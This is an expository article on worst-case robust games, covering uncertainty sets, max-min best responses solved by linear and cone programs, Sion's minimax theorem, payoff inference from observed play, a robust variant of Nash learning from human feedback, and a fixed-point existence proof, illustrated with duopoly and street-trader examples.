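# Worst-case robust games: playing against rivals whose utility functions are uncertain

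## What does it mean not to know a rival's utility function?

In a robust game, players do not know some of the utility functions exactly. Each player knows a set that contains the true functions, called the uncertainty set, but assigns no probabilities to its members. The player then chooses the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff. Robust games combine game theory, which studies decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, with robust optimization, which looks for decisions that hold up for every value an unknown quantity might take. Typical examples are a firm that does not know a competitor's costs and a guard who does not know which target an attacker values most.

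### Games, strategies and equilibria

A game has players, and each player has a set of actions and a utility function, which assigns a number, the payoff, to every combination of the players' actions. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2016) adapts the textbook game Battle of the Sexes, in which Alice and Bob each decide alone whether to go to a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. Alice gets 2 if they meet at Bach, 1 if they meet at Stravinsky and 0 if they miss each other. Bob also wants to meet, but he gets 2 if they meet at Stravinsky and 1 if they meet at Bach.

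A pure strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy picks an action at random, with probabilities the player sets, and its expected payoff is the average payoff weighted by those probabilities. If Bob goes to Bach with probability q, Alice expects 2q from Bach and 1 − q from Stravinsky. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against what the other player does, so Alice's best response is Bach whenever q exceeds 1/3. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile (one strategy for each player) in which every strategy is a best response to the others. This game has three: both go to Bach, both go to Stravinsky, or each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3.

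The theory uses two terms from geometry throughout. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, and consists of all weighted averages of the set's points. For instance, Alice's mixed strategies form the convex hull of her two pure strategies.

### Risk and ambiguity

Under risk a person knows the odds, as with a fair die. Under ambiguity the person knows what might happen but cannot put odds on it, or does not trust the odds they are given. Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, trace the distinction to work by the economist Frank Knight in 1921 and Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. Ellsberg pointed out that people would rather bet on an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls than on one whose mix they do not know. Economists call this preference ambiguity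 aversion. Nehama notes that ambiguity is also called "complete ignorance", "Knightian uncertainty" or "uncertainty".

Robust games contain both known and unknown odds. Suppose Alice thinks there are two possible Bobs, one who will go to Bach and one who will go to Stravinsky, and has no odds for them. If she simply picks one concert, her payoff could be 0. If she goes to Bach with probability 1/3, her expected payoff is 2/3 against either Bob, and no other mix guarantees as much. This is the mixed strategy's worst-case payoff. To calculate it, she averages over her own randomization, whose odds she knows, and then takes the minimum over the two Bobs, whose odds she doesn't know. If she put a probability on each Bob instead, she would gain nothing by randomizing, because either one concert would have the higher average payoff or the two would tie.

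### How a rival's utility function enters

Neither of Alice's expected payoffs, 2q and 1 − q, contains Bob's utility function. In general, once a player takes the rivals' strategies as given, its expected payoff depends only on those strategies and its own utility function. Someone who knew for certain what Bob would do could therefore ignore his utility function. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, make the same observation about Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before replying. The follower need not consider the leader's utility function, because the leader has already declared the strategy.

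Bob's tastes matter to Alice only as evidence about q. In an equilibrium, however, they do determine behaviour. For example, Bob's payoffs set Alice's probability at 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium, because at any other probability he would not be willing to randomize.

There is an exception when a rival's private information bears directly on what an outcome is worth to the player. Bergemann and Morris (2017), in *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness*, give the example of auctions for used cars or oil tracts, in which one bidder may know something about the object's value to all of them. The other bidders are then unsure of their own payoffs, which is a different problem from being unsure of a rival's.

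A theory of rivals with unknown utility functions needs a rule for deriving a set of possible behaviours from a set of possible utility functions. Researchers have used at least three such rules, often under similar names, and these lead to different recommendations.

### Three models of the same duopoly

The Cournot duopoly, a standard model of two firms that choose how much to produce, shows the differences in numbers. *Optimism in Games with Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Lee and Walrand, 2009) studies a version of it, scaled up here to give round figures. The firms make x₁ and x₂ units and sell them at a price of 120 − x₁ − x₂. Each unit costs firm 1 c₁ and firm 2 c₂, both between 0 and 36. Firm 1's profit is x₁(120 − x₁ − x₂) − c₁x₁, and its best response is x₁ = (120 − c₁ − x₂)/2. The rival's cost c₂ appears in neither expression. If both costs were 18 and both firms knew it, each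 would make 34 units.

Suppose first that no firm knows any of the costs, including its own. This is a robust game as Crespi and colleagues define it, in which payoffs are uncertain to everybody and nobody has private information. A firm's strategy is then a single output, since it has no private information on which the output could depend. Whatever the rival produces, a firm's worst case is that its own cost is 36. Both firms therefore plan for a cost of 36 and produce 28. Each is cautious only because it doesn't know its own cost. If both firms knew their own and each other's costs, they would have no uncertainty to guard against.

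Crespi and colleagues also let the amount of uncertainty vary. Their uncertainty set widens around a reference value, here 18, as a level δ rises from 0 to 1, so the costs lie between 18 − 18δ and 18 + 18δ. Each firm then produces 34 − 6δ units. At δ = 0, this is the nominal game, the ordinary game with every uncertain payoff fixed at its reference value.

If each firm knows its own cost but not its rival's, a strategy is now a plan that states an output for every cost the firm might have. Each firm knows the other's plan but not the other's cost. Nehama calls such games "games with type ambiguity", where a type is a player's private information, here its cost. Each firm considers the worst case over its rival's possible types, taking the rival's plan as fixed. In the duopoly, the equilibrium plan is to make 40 − c/2 units at cost c, which agrees with Lee and Walrand's solution for two pessimistic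 firms. A rival following this plan makes at most 40 units, when its cost is zero. A firm with a cost of 10 prepares for that case by making 35. If both firms instead believed the other's cost to be 18 on average, a firm with a cost of 10 would make 38.

A more suspicious player does not assume that it knows its rival's plan, and fears every output that would be rational for some possible rival. Bergemann and Morris work out which actions those are when players know their own types and think every rival type possible. They repeatedly delete the actions that are not a best response to any belief about what remains. In the duopoly, a firm never does best to make more than 60 units, even if it has no costs and no competition. Since its rival will therefore make at most 60, a firm never does best to make fewer than 12, which is a high-cost firm's best response to 60. The upper bound then falls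 to 54, the lower bound rises to 15, the upper bound falls to 52.5, and the bounds converge to 16 and 52. *Informational Robustness of Common Belief in Rationality* (2021) credits this way of reasoning, called belief-free rationalizability, to Pierpaolo Battigalli.

*Informational Robustness of Common Belief in Rationality* dates the idea to two papers of his, from 1999 and 2003.

A firm with a cost of 10 that guards against 52 units from its rival makes 29 units, six fewer than it would if it knew its rival's plan. If both firms reason this way, each makes between 16 and 34 units, so neither ever faces the 52 it guards against. In the model with known plans, the firm guards against 40 units, which its rival does make whenever the rival's cost is zero. Lee and Walrand call such ranges consistent sets and find them of limited use because they may be large and give players little guidance.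 In another of their games, where two players draw on a shared resource, the range runs from zero to the highest level any player could want.

The same fear is easier to manage when a player can commit to a strategy first. Kroer and colleagues consider a leader who knows only a set of possible follower utilities. For each strategy the leader might commit to, they find every possible follower's best reply and rate the strategy by the reply that is worst for the leader. That reply now depends on the leader's own choice. If the firm with a cost of 10 can announce its output x first, the worst reply is (120 − x)/2, from a follower with no costs. The firm's best announcement is then 50 units, far above the 29 or 35 it would produce if it moved at the same time as its rival.

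Replacing an uncertainty set with its convex hull adds all the weighted averages of its members. This changes nothing when a player is unsure of its own payoffs, because an average of two payoffs is never below the lower one, but it can matter when the player is guarding against a follower's replies. Suppose an attacker values three targets at either 3, 2 and 0 or 0, 2 and 3. Neither attacker would choose the middle target, but one with the average values, 1.5, 2 and 1.5, would. Including that attacker in the set would lower the worst-case payoff of a guard who had left the middle target open.

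### Where the idea came from

Worst-case reasoning is as old as game theory. John von Neumann proved his minimax theorem for two-person zero-sum games in 1928. Kjeldsen (2001) recounts in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* that he gave a completely different proof in 1944, in the first coherent book on game theory. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so each player knows the rival's utility function, and a player who maximizes its guaranteed payoff is guarding against exactly what a rational rival wants to do. In other games, the reply that hurts a player most may also be a poor choice for the rival.

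The economist John Harsanyi published "Bargaining in ignorance of the opponent's utility function" in 1962, and then developed the general theory that still dominates the field in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I–III* (1967). In that theory, each player has a subjective probability distribution over whatever it does not know, including payoff functions. This turns ambiguity into risk, which is convenient when a player has grounds for the probabilities and less so when it has none.

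Robust optimization, which Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski helped to develop in the late 1990s, offered a way to do without probabilities. Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas brought it into game theory in 2006. They defined a robust-optimization equilibrium, or robust equilibrium, as a profile in which every player's strategy is a worst-case best response, meaning that it has the highest worst-case payoff against the others' strategies. Nishimura, Hayashi and Fukushima, in *ロバスト Nash均衡問題の半正定値相補性問題への変換*, credit the model to Hayashi, Yamashita and Fukushima as well, and call the equilibrium a robust Nash equilibrium. Over the same period, researchers also studied games between leaders and followers, many of them about guards and attackers. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) lists studies from 2011 onward in which the leader knows only intervals for the payoffs.

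### Other things called a robust equilibrium

"Robust equilibrium" can also mean an equilibrium that survives small changes to the payoffs. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, following a tradition of refinements that goes back to the 1970s and aims to rule out fragile Nash equilibria. They call an equilibrium robust if the same strategies remain an equilibrium in every game close enough to the original. They measure closeness by the slopes of the payoff functions, because a jagged change can upset any equilibrium, even if it barely alters the payoffs themselves.

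The players in that theory need not be uncertain or cautious. Alice and Bob's meeting at Bach passes the test because a slight change in what the concerts are worth gives neither of them a reason to leave. Their mixed equilibrium fails because, if Alice's payoff at Bach rises from 2 to 2.1, Bob's probability of going there has to fall from 0.333 to 0.323. The robust equilibrium of the duopoly in which nobody knows the costs is different, since it need not be an equilibrium of the nominal game at all. For example, with both costs at 18, a firm whose rival makes 28 units would want to make 37.

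Two other uses of "robust" assume that every utility function is known but that rivals may not play as predicted. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) defines a "strategically robust equilibrium", in which each player guards against small deviations from the others' equilibrium behaviour, whatever their cause. In its opening example, a car approaches a family at the kerb. In one Nash equilibrium the car keeps its speed because the family waits, which ends in disaster if the family steps out. With a suitable degree of strategic robustness, the car slows down. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) protects the leader against a follower who picks a slightly suboptimal reply. Kroer and colleagues use the name "robust Stackelberg equilibrium" for a different concept, which protects the leader against a follower who replies optimally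 to payoffs the leader cannot see.

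## How is a worst-case best response computed?

To find a worst-case best response, a player solves one optimization problem inside another. For each strategy, the inner problem finds the lowest expected payoff that the strategy could give. The outer problem then looks for the strategy whose lowest payoff is highest. If x is the player's mixed strategy, x₋ᵢ the rivals' strategies and U the uncertainty set, the player solves

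max over x of [ min over u in U of u(x, x₋ᵢ) ].

Computing a worst-case best response is a max-min problem. It is as if an adversary sees the player's strategy and then picks the utility function from U that hurts the player most. This adversary is not one of the rivals, whose strategies stay fixed. Whether several players who reason this way can be in equilibrium is a separate question.

### A trader with two goods

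Suppose a street trader has room on a cart for either ice cream or umbrellas. Given what the rival traders will do, ice cream pays 4 in the sun and nothing in the rain, and umbrellas pay nothing in the sun and 2 in the rain. The trader doesn't know how likely sun or rain is.

Once the rivals' strategies are fixed, each utility function in U gives a list of expected payoffs, one for each action. The trader has two such lists, (4, 0) for sun and (0, 2) for rain.

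A trader who always brings the same good earns nothing when the weather is wrong for it. One who brings ice cream with probability p expects 4p in the sun and 2(1 − p) in the rain, and the worst case is the smaller of the two. Raising p increases the first and reduces the second, so the worst case is best when they are equal. That happens at p = 1/3, where the trader expects 4/3 in either weather. The trader brings ice cream less often than umbrellas because it earns more when it sells, so a smaller probability gives the same expected payoff.

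The guarantee of 4/3 applies to the trader's average earnings. On any given day the trader earns 4, 2 or 0, so a trader who goes out only once may earn nothing.

Under any single list, the expected payoff is linear in the strategy, so its graph is a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two actions). The worst-case payoff at each strategy is given by the lowest line at that point. The trader's graph is therefore shaped like a tent, rising along 4p until p = 1/3 and then falling along 2(1 − p).

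Functions of this kind are concave, which means that the value at a mix of two strategies is never below the same mix of their values. For example, suppose two strategies have worst-case payoffs of 1 and 2. Whichever list is the true one, they yield at least 1 and 2, so an even mix of them yields at least 1.5. This holds for any U, even a set of separate points. Concavity makes the outer problem much easier, because a search that keeps going uphill cannot get stuck below the maximum.

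### From corners to inequalities

When U is finite, the player's problem is a linear program, in which one maximizes a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Standard software solves very large linear programs quickly. The trick is to add a variable v for the guaranteed payoff and require that no list pays less than v. The trader's program is to maximize v subject to

v ≤ 4p, v ≤ 2(1 − p) and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.

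The same method works when U is a polyhedron, a set with flat sides, such as a polygon or a cube. If a linear function has a lowest value on a polyhedron with corners, it reaches that value at a corner. The player therefore needs only one constraint per corner, even though U contains infinitely many lists.

A polyhedron can have a huge number of corners. If a player has 20 actions and knows only that each action's payoff lies in some interval, U has 2²⁰ corners, just over a million. But 40 inequalities, an upper and a lower limit for each action, describe U completely. Linear-programming duality lets the player work from these inequalities instead of the corners.

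Imagine that the trader knows less about the weather and more about the books. Neither good ever loses money, and the payoff from ice cream plus twice the payoff from umbrellas always comes to at least 4. If a₁ is the payoff from ice cream and a₂ the payoff from umbrellas, then

a₁ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ 0 and a₁ + 2a₂ ≥ 4.

The corners of this region are the lists from before, (4, 0) and (0, 2). To find a guarantee without using the corners, the trader multiplies the last inequality by some number y ≥ 0, which gives ya₁ + 2ya₂ ≥ 4y. If the trader brings ice cream with probability at least y and umbrellas with probability at least 2y, the expected payoff is at least 4y, because neither payoff is negative.

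Each suitable y thus proves that a strategy guarantees at least 4y, and by the duality theorem the largest such bound equals the strategy's exact worst-case payoff. The trader can therefore choose p and y together to maximize 4y subject to y ≤ p and 2y ≤ 1 − p. The solution is y = p = 1/3, which guarantees 4/3, as before. The multiplier y also measures how much the guarantee depends on the inequality. If the trader learned that the weighted sum was always at least 5 rather than 4, the guarantee would rise by 1/3, to 5/3.

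In general, let U contain every list a that satisfies Da ≥ d, where each row of the matrix D, with the matching entry of d, gives one inequality. As long as U is not empty and the inner minimum is finite, the player can solve the following linear program:

maximize d·y over x and y, subject to Dᵀy = x, y ≥ 0, x ≥ 0 and x₁ + … + xₙ = 1.

The method adds one variable for each inequality, so the 20-action problem needs 40 extra variables and doesn't require listing the corners. The method also works if the inequalities describe whole payoff tables, because averaging a table over the rivals' fixed strategies is a linear operation, which turns a bounded polyhedron of tables into a polyhedron of lists of expected payoffs.

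### What if the adversary moves first?

Suppose instead that the adversary must announce the weather before the trader chooses a strategy. If it announces sun, the trader brings ice cream and gets 4. If it announces rain, the trader brings umbrellas and gets 2. The adversary will choose rain, so the trader gets 2, which is more than the 4/3 available when the trader moves first. The player never does worse by moving second, since it can choose its strategy after seeing the payoffs.

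The gap closes, and the order of moves no longer matters, if the adversary can also announce averages of the two lists. Suppose the adversary puts weight w on sun and 1 − w on rain. Ice cream then pays 4w, umbrellas pay 2(1 − w), and the trader takes whichever is larger. The adversary's best choice is w = 1/3, where both goods pay 4/3.

Letting the adversary average the lists replaces U with its convex hull, here the line segment from (4, 0) to (0, 2). This does not change what the trader can guarantee by moving first, since an average is never below the lowest of its parts. The hull helps the adversary only when the adversary moves first, because some averages leave the trader with a lower best payoff than either pure sun or pure rain.

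When the adversary can choose any list in the hull, the game also has a saddle point, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by moving alone. The trader brings ice cream with probability 1/3, and the adversary picks the list (4/3, 4/3). The trader can't gain by switching because every strategy yields 4/3 against that list, and the adversary can't lower the trader's payoff because every average of sun and rain yields 4/3 against the trader's strategy. No saddle point exists if the adversary has to choose between pure sun and pure rain.

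The minimax theorem explains when this works. Von Neumann's version of 1928 covers two-person zero-sum games with finitely many actions in which both sides can randomize. In such a game, the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold that player. A more general version, from Maurice Sion in 1958, applies under these conditions:

- The player and the adversary each choose from a convex set that is compact, which in finite dimensions means closed and bounded.
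- The payoff is a continuous function of the two choices.
- For each choice by the adversary, the payoff is concave in the player's choice.
- For each choice by the player, the payoff is convex in the adversary's choice.

Max-min and min-max are then equal, and a saddle point exists. Sion's original conditions are weaker and require only one of the sets to be compact. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) also credits Ky Fan's 1953 work for the convex case.

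A player with finitely many actions who can randomize meets most of these conditions automatically. The set of mixed strategies is convex and compact, and the expected payoff is linear in the strategy and in the list, so it is both concave and convex in each. Only the conditions on U can fail. If U is compact but not convex, replacing it with its convex hull makes it convex without changing the guarantee.

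Sion's version also covers games like the Cournot duopoly, where a firm's profit is not linear in the quantity it chooses. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) notes that a utility function can be linear in its unknown parameters without being linear in the player's decision. The firm's profit, x₁(120 − x₁ − x₂) − c₁x₁, is linear in the unknown cost c₁ and concave in the output x₁. When the rival makes 28 units, the saddle point is an output of 28 and a cost of 36, so the firm's best strategy does not require randomizing.

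Without concavity, there may be no saddle point. For example, a trader who cannot randomize can guarantee nothing, but an adversary who announces an average first cannot hold the trader below 4/3. For problems that are neither concave for the maximizer nor convex for the minimizer, *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* instead studies points that only nearly satisfy the slope conditions for a local equilibrium.

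A saddle point certifies that its strategy has the best possible guarantee. No strategy earns more than 4/3 against the list (4/3, 4/3), so none can guarantee more than 4/3. A linear-programming solver finds this certificate along with the strategy, because the multipliers on the corner constraints are the adversary's weights, here 1/3 for sun and 2/3 for rain.

Engineers sometimes use the certificate as a shortcut by looking for the least favourable conditions and then designing the best system for them. Verdú studied this approach for filters that must work with imperfectly known signals and noise, and gave a regularity condition under which the resulting design is also the robust one. The shortcut is incomplete in the trader's problem because every strategy, including always bringing ice cream, is optimal against (4/3, 4/3), but only one guarantees 4/3.

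### The shape of the uncertainty set

The payoff a player can guarantee depends on which errors can happen together. Suppose the trader must now choose between a north market and a south market, each with a nominal payoff of 3. Either figure could be wrong by as much as 1.

If each error can take any value up to 1 regardless of the other, U is a square, or a box when there are more actions. The worst corner is (2, 2), where every strategy earns 2. In general, when U is a box, a player can pick the action with the highest minimum payoff, and randomizing cannot raise the worst-case payoff any further.

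A box does not need to be convex for this to work. If each market could pay only 2 or 4, the adversary would still choose 2 for both, whatever the trader did and whoever moved first. A similar property helps with multi-step decisions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that robust policies can be computed efficiently when uncertainty sets are "rectangular", meaning that the adversary chooses separately for each situation (or for each action in it). The efficient methods generally do not work for sets without this structure.

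Suppose instead that the errors lie in a disc of radius 1, so that the sum of their squares is at most 1. Both markets can no longer be off by 1 at the same time. The adversary does the most damage by pushing the payoffs directly against the trader's strategy, which lowers the expected payoff by the strategy's length, √(x₁² + x₂²). The worst-case payoff is thus

a·x − √(x₁² + x₂²), with a = (3, 3).

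A trader who goes north for certain has a strategy of length 1 and a guarantee of 2. An even mix has a length of about 0.71 and guarantees 2.29, because the adversary has to spread the error over both markets and can lower the payoff in each by only 0.71.

| Possible errors in the two payoffs | Shape of U | Guarantee from one market | Guarantee from an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each up to 1, regardless of the other | Square | 2 | 2 |
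| Squares of the errors sum to at most 1 | Disc | 2 | 2.29 |
| Sizes of the errors sum to at most 1 | Diamond | 2 | 2.5 |
| Equal and opposite, up to 1 each | Line segment | 2 | 3 |

The disc, diamond and segment all fit inside the square, so part of the difference is that they contain less uncertainty, but shape matters too. With a disc just large enough to cover the square (a radius of about 1.41), one market guarantees 1.59 and an even mix guarantees 2, so mixing helps even though the trader is more uncertain than with the square.

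### Why does mixing hedge?

Mixing, like holding several shares, reduces risk when the payoffs cannot all be at their worst together. In the segment, the south does well whenever the north does badly, so the even mix removes the risk completely. In the square, the two markets vary independently, so both can be at their worst together and mixing does not help. With n equally good markets and errors in a ball of radius 1, an even mix guarantees 3 − 1/√n, which is 2.5 for four markets and 2.9 for a hundred.

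Hedging can make it worthwhile to sometimes choose an action with a lower nominal payoff. If the south market's nominal payoff is 2.5 instead of 3, and the errors lie in the disc of radius 1, the trader does best to go south about 31 percent of the time. That guarantees 2.09, compared with 2 for always going north. Mixing helps as long as the nominal payoffs differ by less than 1, the radius of the disc.

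The trader may also know one market better than the other. If both nominal payoffs are 3 but the south market's can be wrong by at most 0.5, the disc becomes an ellipse. The best plan is then to go south 80 percent of the time, which guarantees 2.55, compared with 2.5 for always going south.

All of this assumes that the adversary sees the trader's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If the adversary moves after the draw, mixing no longer protects the trader, because the adversary can lower the payoff to 2 wherever the trader turns up. Every mix then guarantees 2. The adversary can choose the worst value of each action separately, which has the same effect as replacing the uncertainty set with the smallest box that contains it. For the trader with ice cream and umbrellas, the guarantee falls from 4/3 to 0.

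The imaginary adversary should move before the draw when the unknown payoffs are facts that the draw does not affect, such as the weather or the trader's own costs. It should move after the draw when something in the world reacts to the action actually taken.

Even when the true payoffs are fixed, the player must follow the random draw to get the higher guarantee from mixing. For the trader whose nominal payoffs are 3 in the north and 2.5 in the south, the worst-case payoffs are 2 and 1.5. If the draw selects south, a trader who recalculates the worst case at that point will go north instead. A trader who always does this will always go north, which guarantees 2 instead of 2.09.

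The shape of U also determines what kind of program the player must solve. Boxes and other polyhedra lead to linear programs. A disc or an ellipse introduces a square root, which makes the problem a second-order cone program, another convex problem that standard software solves efficiently. Nishimura and colleagues consider players who are also unsure of their rivals' strategies. If the uncertainty sets are balls, each player's problem becomes a semidefinite program, a more general type in which some of the unknowns form a matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

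The choice of shape should depend on what the player knows about the errors. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) compares two measures of how far a group of payoff tables differs from a common original. Limiting the largest error gives a polyhedron, which suits errors that stay within known bounds. Limiting the sum of squared errors gives an ellipsoid, which suits errors that are usually small but occasionally large.

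### Where do uncertainty sets come from?

An uncertainty set can come from measurements, expert opinion or a sample of past cases. In the scenario approach, the player replaces U with observed cases and imposes one constraint for each. According to *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, this gives guarantees that hold with a stated probability, even if nobody knows the distribution of the cases or the shape of the true set.

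Another source is the past behaviour of people who knew the payoffs. Suppose a newcomer takes over the stall of a retired trader and has records of where that trader went. The only rival went north half the time and south half the time, and the retired trader always went north. If the retired trader was playing a best response, then

The payoffs in the north with and without the rival there add up to at least as much as the payoffs in the south with and without the rival there.

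The inequality is linear in the unknown payoffs. If two payoff tables satisfy it, so does any average of them, so the tables consistent with the records form a convex set. Each further action the retired trader could have taken adds another inequality of the same kind. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) call the resulting set the feasible payoff set in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*. With upper and lower limits on the payoffs, this set is a polyhedron to which the linear program applies.

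This set alone, however, is nearly useless for worst-case reasoning, because watching people play shows which actions they prefer but not how much they earn. Barbara and colleagues note that a table of zeros is consistent with any behaviour, since someone who gets nothing everywhere has no reason to prefer one action to another. The same is true of any table with identical entries. If payoffs can be as low as −1, the set includes a table with −1 everywhere, so the worst-case payoff of every strategy is −1.

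A record of earnings fixes this. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* considers an observer who sees both the players' behaviour and their expected payoffs, such as two firms' decisions and their quarterly revenue. The payoffs add one linear equation for each player. Suppose the retired trader earned an average of 3. As long as the rival behaves as before, the newcomer can guarantee 3 by copying the retired trader. No strategy guarantees more, because every other strategy earns 3 or less under every table in the set. The linear program becomes useful when the rival changes strategy, because the answer can then no longer be read directly from the records.

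The 2016 study also allows payoffs to vary slightly between observations, as they might between cities or from day to day. The observer assumes only that the variations lie in a known convex set. Convex optimization then exactly describes the set of games that fit the observations, and an algorithm computes the diameter of this set of games. If the diameter is small, the observations nearly determine the game.

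The newcomer's inequality also requires everyone's exact probabilities of play, but a finite record gives only estimates. Barbara and colleagues show that a tiny error in these estimates can greatly change the feasible set. If the retired trader never went south, the newcomer can infer that north was at least as good. But if the trader went south with even a one-in-a-million probability in an exact equilibrium, the two markets must have been equally good, because a player randomizes only between equally good actions. The feasible set then shrinks to the part of the region where this equality holds. No fixed number of observations can distinguish a probability of zero from an arbitrarily small one, so the newcomer can't reliably learn the exact set in general.

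One solution is to assume that every action people use has some minimum probability. If the minimum is 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 observations are enough to see a given action at least once with 95 percent confidence. Another solution is to accept approximate equilibria, in which players may fall short of a best response by a small amount α. Barbara and colleagues prove that the set is then learnable, although the number of observations needed grows as α shrinks.

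Allowing approximate equilibria is also safer for a worst-case player. The larger set of possible payoffs still contains the true ones if the observed play was an exact equilibrium, so the guarantee stays valid, though it may be lower than necessary. A set that is too small could exclude the true payoffs and invalidate the guarantee.

A problem can be hard to solve even when the set of possible payoffs is convex. In *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer (2019) study what observed behaviour implies about a game with different rules, such as a new auction format. They look for the best and worst outcomes across all approximate equilibria that fit the data. Finding these outcomes is NP-hard even with two players, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The newcomer's problem is simpler because the rival's new strategy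 is given, whereas Peysakhovich and colleagues also have to predict how everyone would adapt.

### Language models and uncertain preferences

A recent max-min problem comes from the training of large language models. Developers train these models partly on human judgements about which of two responses is better. One method, Nash learning from human feedback, treats this training as a zero-sum game in which two players each choose a response to a prompt. A player's payoff is the probability that people would prefer its response. Developers have to estimate these probabilities from limited and inconsistent data.

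*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversary who chooses both the competing strategy and the table of preference probabilities. The table must lie within a distance ρ of the estimated one. This distance adds up the changes to all pairs of responses, so a single limit applies to the whole table, as with the disc and unlike the box. Narrow preferences require the least distance to reverse. Changing a 54 percent preference to an even split adds only about 0.003 to the distance.

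The adversary controls two things at once, which creates a difficulty that did not arise in the trader's problem. The expected win rate multiplies the competitor's probabilities by the preference probabilities, and a product is not convex in its two factors jointly. For example, the product of two numbers is 0 at (0, 1) and at (1, 0) but 0.25 halfway between them, where a convex function could be at most 0. The payoff is therefore not convex in the adversary's choice, so Sion's theorem does not apply directly.

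Ahmed and colleagues get around this by solving a substitute problem. A penalty on each unit of distance from the estimated table replaces the adversary's fixed budget, and the player helps to set the penalty rate. The competitor also incurs a penalty, with strength τ, for straying from a reference strategy. If τ times the lowest allowed rate is at least 1/4, the curvature of the two penalties outweighs the product, and the problem becomes convex for the adversary. Ahmed and colleagues can then use Sion's theorem, and they prove that their algorithm converges to a saddle point of the substitute problem.

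Ahmed and colleagues do not prove this for the original problem, but they bound the difference between it and the substitute. Apart from a small error that the user can control, the substitute understates the player's guarantee by at most ρ times the lowest allowed price. That bound can be very loose. In their experiment with small payoff tables, τ is 0.05, so the lowest price would have to be at least 5. With ρ at 0.2, the bound then allows an error of at least 1, the entire range of a win rate. An additional assumption removes this error, but they do not claim that their experiments verify any of the guarantees. The theorems also require a finite list of responses to each prompt, so they do not cover the version that trains language models to write freely.

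The original problem would have a saddle point if the adversary could randomize over pairs of competitors and preference tables, for the same reason that averaging sun and rain produced one in the trader's problem. But the worst pair would be no easier to find.

In the experiment with small tables, Ahmed and colleagues compared the robust method with the ordinary one on 60 problems. When they tested the robust method at the level of uncertainty they had trained it for, it had a better worst case on all 60 and closed 91 to 97 percent of the gap to the best possible guarantee. When they trained it for a ρ of 0.4 and tested it at 0.05, it beat the ordinary method on none of them. They also trained two versions of a language model to write summaries and had three other models judge them. The judges chose the robust model's summaries 58 to 73 percent of the time in five of the six comparisons,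 and the sixth was a tie.

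## Under what conditions does a robust equilibrium exist?

Every robust game with finitely many players and actions has a robust equilibrium if the players can randomize and the possible payoffs are bounded. Aghassi and Bertsimas proved this in 2006 for games without private information (Theorem 2), and they also cover games in which players have private types. If the uncertainty set U contains only one payoff table, the theorem reduces to John Nash's 1950 result that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

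Suppose the street trader who chooses between ice cream and umbrellas now has a rival with the same choice. A trader who alone brings ice cream earns 4 in the sun, and one who alone brings umbrellas earns 2 in the rain. If both bring the same good, they split these takings equally. Neither knows the weather in advance, so U contains two tables, one for sun and one for rain.

If the rival brings ice cream with probability q, a trader who brings it with probability p expects p(4 − 2q) in the sun and (1 − p)(1 + q) in the rain. The worst-case payoff is highest where these are equal, at

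p = (1 + q)/(5 − q).

In a robust equilibrium, each trader responds to the other in this way. This happens only when both bring ice cream with probability 2 − √3, or about 0.27, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.93 in either weather.

### Proof by a fixed point

The general proof shows that such a solution exists without calculating it. Let ρᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) be player i's worst-case payoff from strategy xᵢ when the rivals play x₋ᵢ. The proof has four steps.

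**The worst-case payoff is continuous.** Suppose every payoff in every table lies between −M and M. If the players change their strategies slightly, the probability of each outcome changes slightly. If the sizes of these changes add up to s, the expected payoff under any one table changes by at most Ms. This limit is the same for every table, so the lowest expected payoff also changes by at most Ms. Without a bound on payoffs, the worst-case payoff can jump, and an equilibrium may not exist.

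The same argument works if U isn't closed, meaning that it lacks some of its boundary points. There may then be no worst table, and the worst-case payoff is the highest number that no table's expected payoff falls below.

**The worst-case payoff is concave in the player's own strategy.** When the rivals' strategies are fixed, the expected payoff under each table is linear in the player's probabilities. The worst-case payoff is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave, like the single trader's tent-shaped graph. This argument uses the players' ability to randomize and works for any U. It doesn't show that the worst-case payoff is concave in everyone's strategies at once, and it need not be.

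**The best responses are well behaved.** They have three properties:

- At least one worst-case best response always exists, because a continuous function reaches a maximum on a compact set. The set of mixed strategies is compact because the player has finitely many actions.
- The best responses form a convex set. If two strategies both reach the maximum, concavity implies that any mix of them does at least as well, so it reaches the maximum too.
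- The best responses have a closed graph. Suppose the rivals' strategies approach some limit, and the player's best responses to them approach a limit as well. At each stage, the player's strategy does at least as well as any alternative. By continuity, this is still true in the limit, so the player's limiting strategy is a best response to the rivals' limiting strategies.

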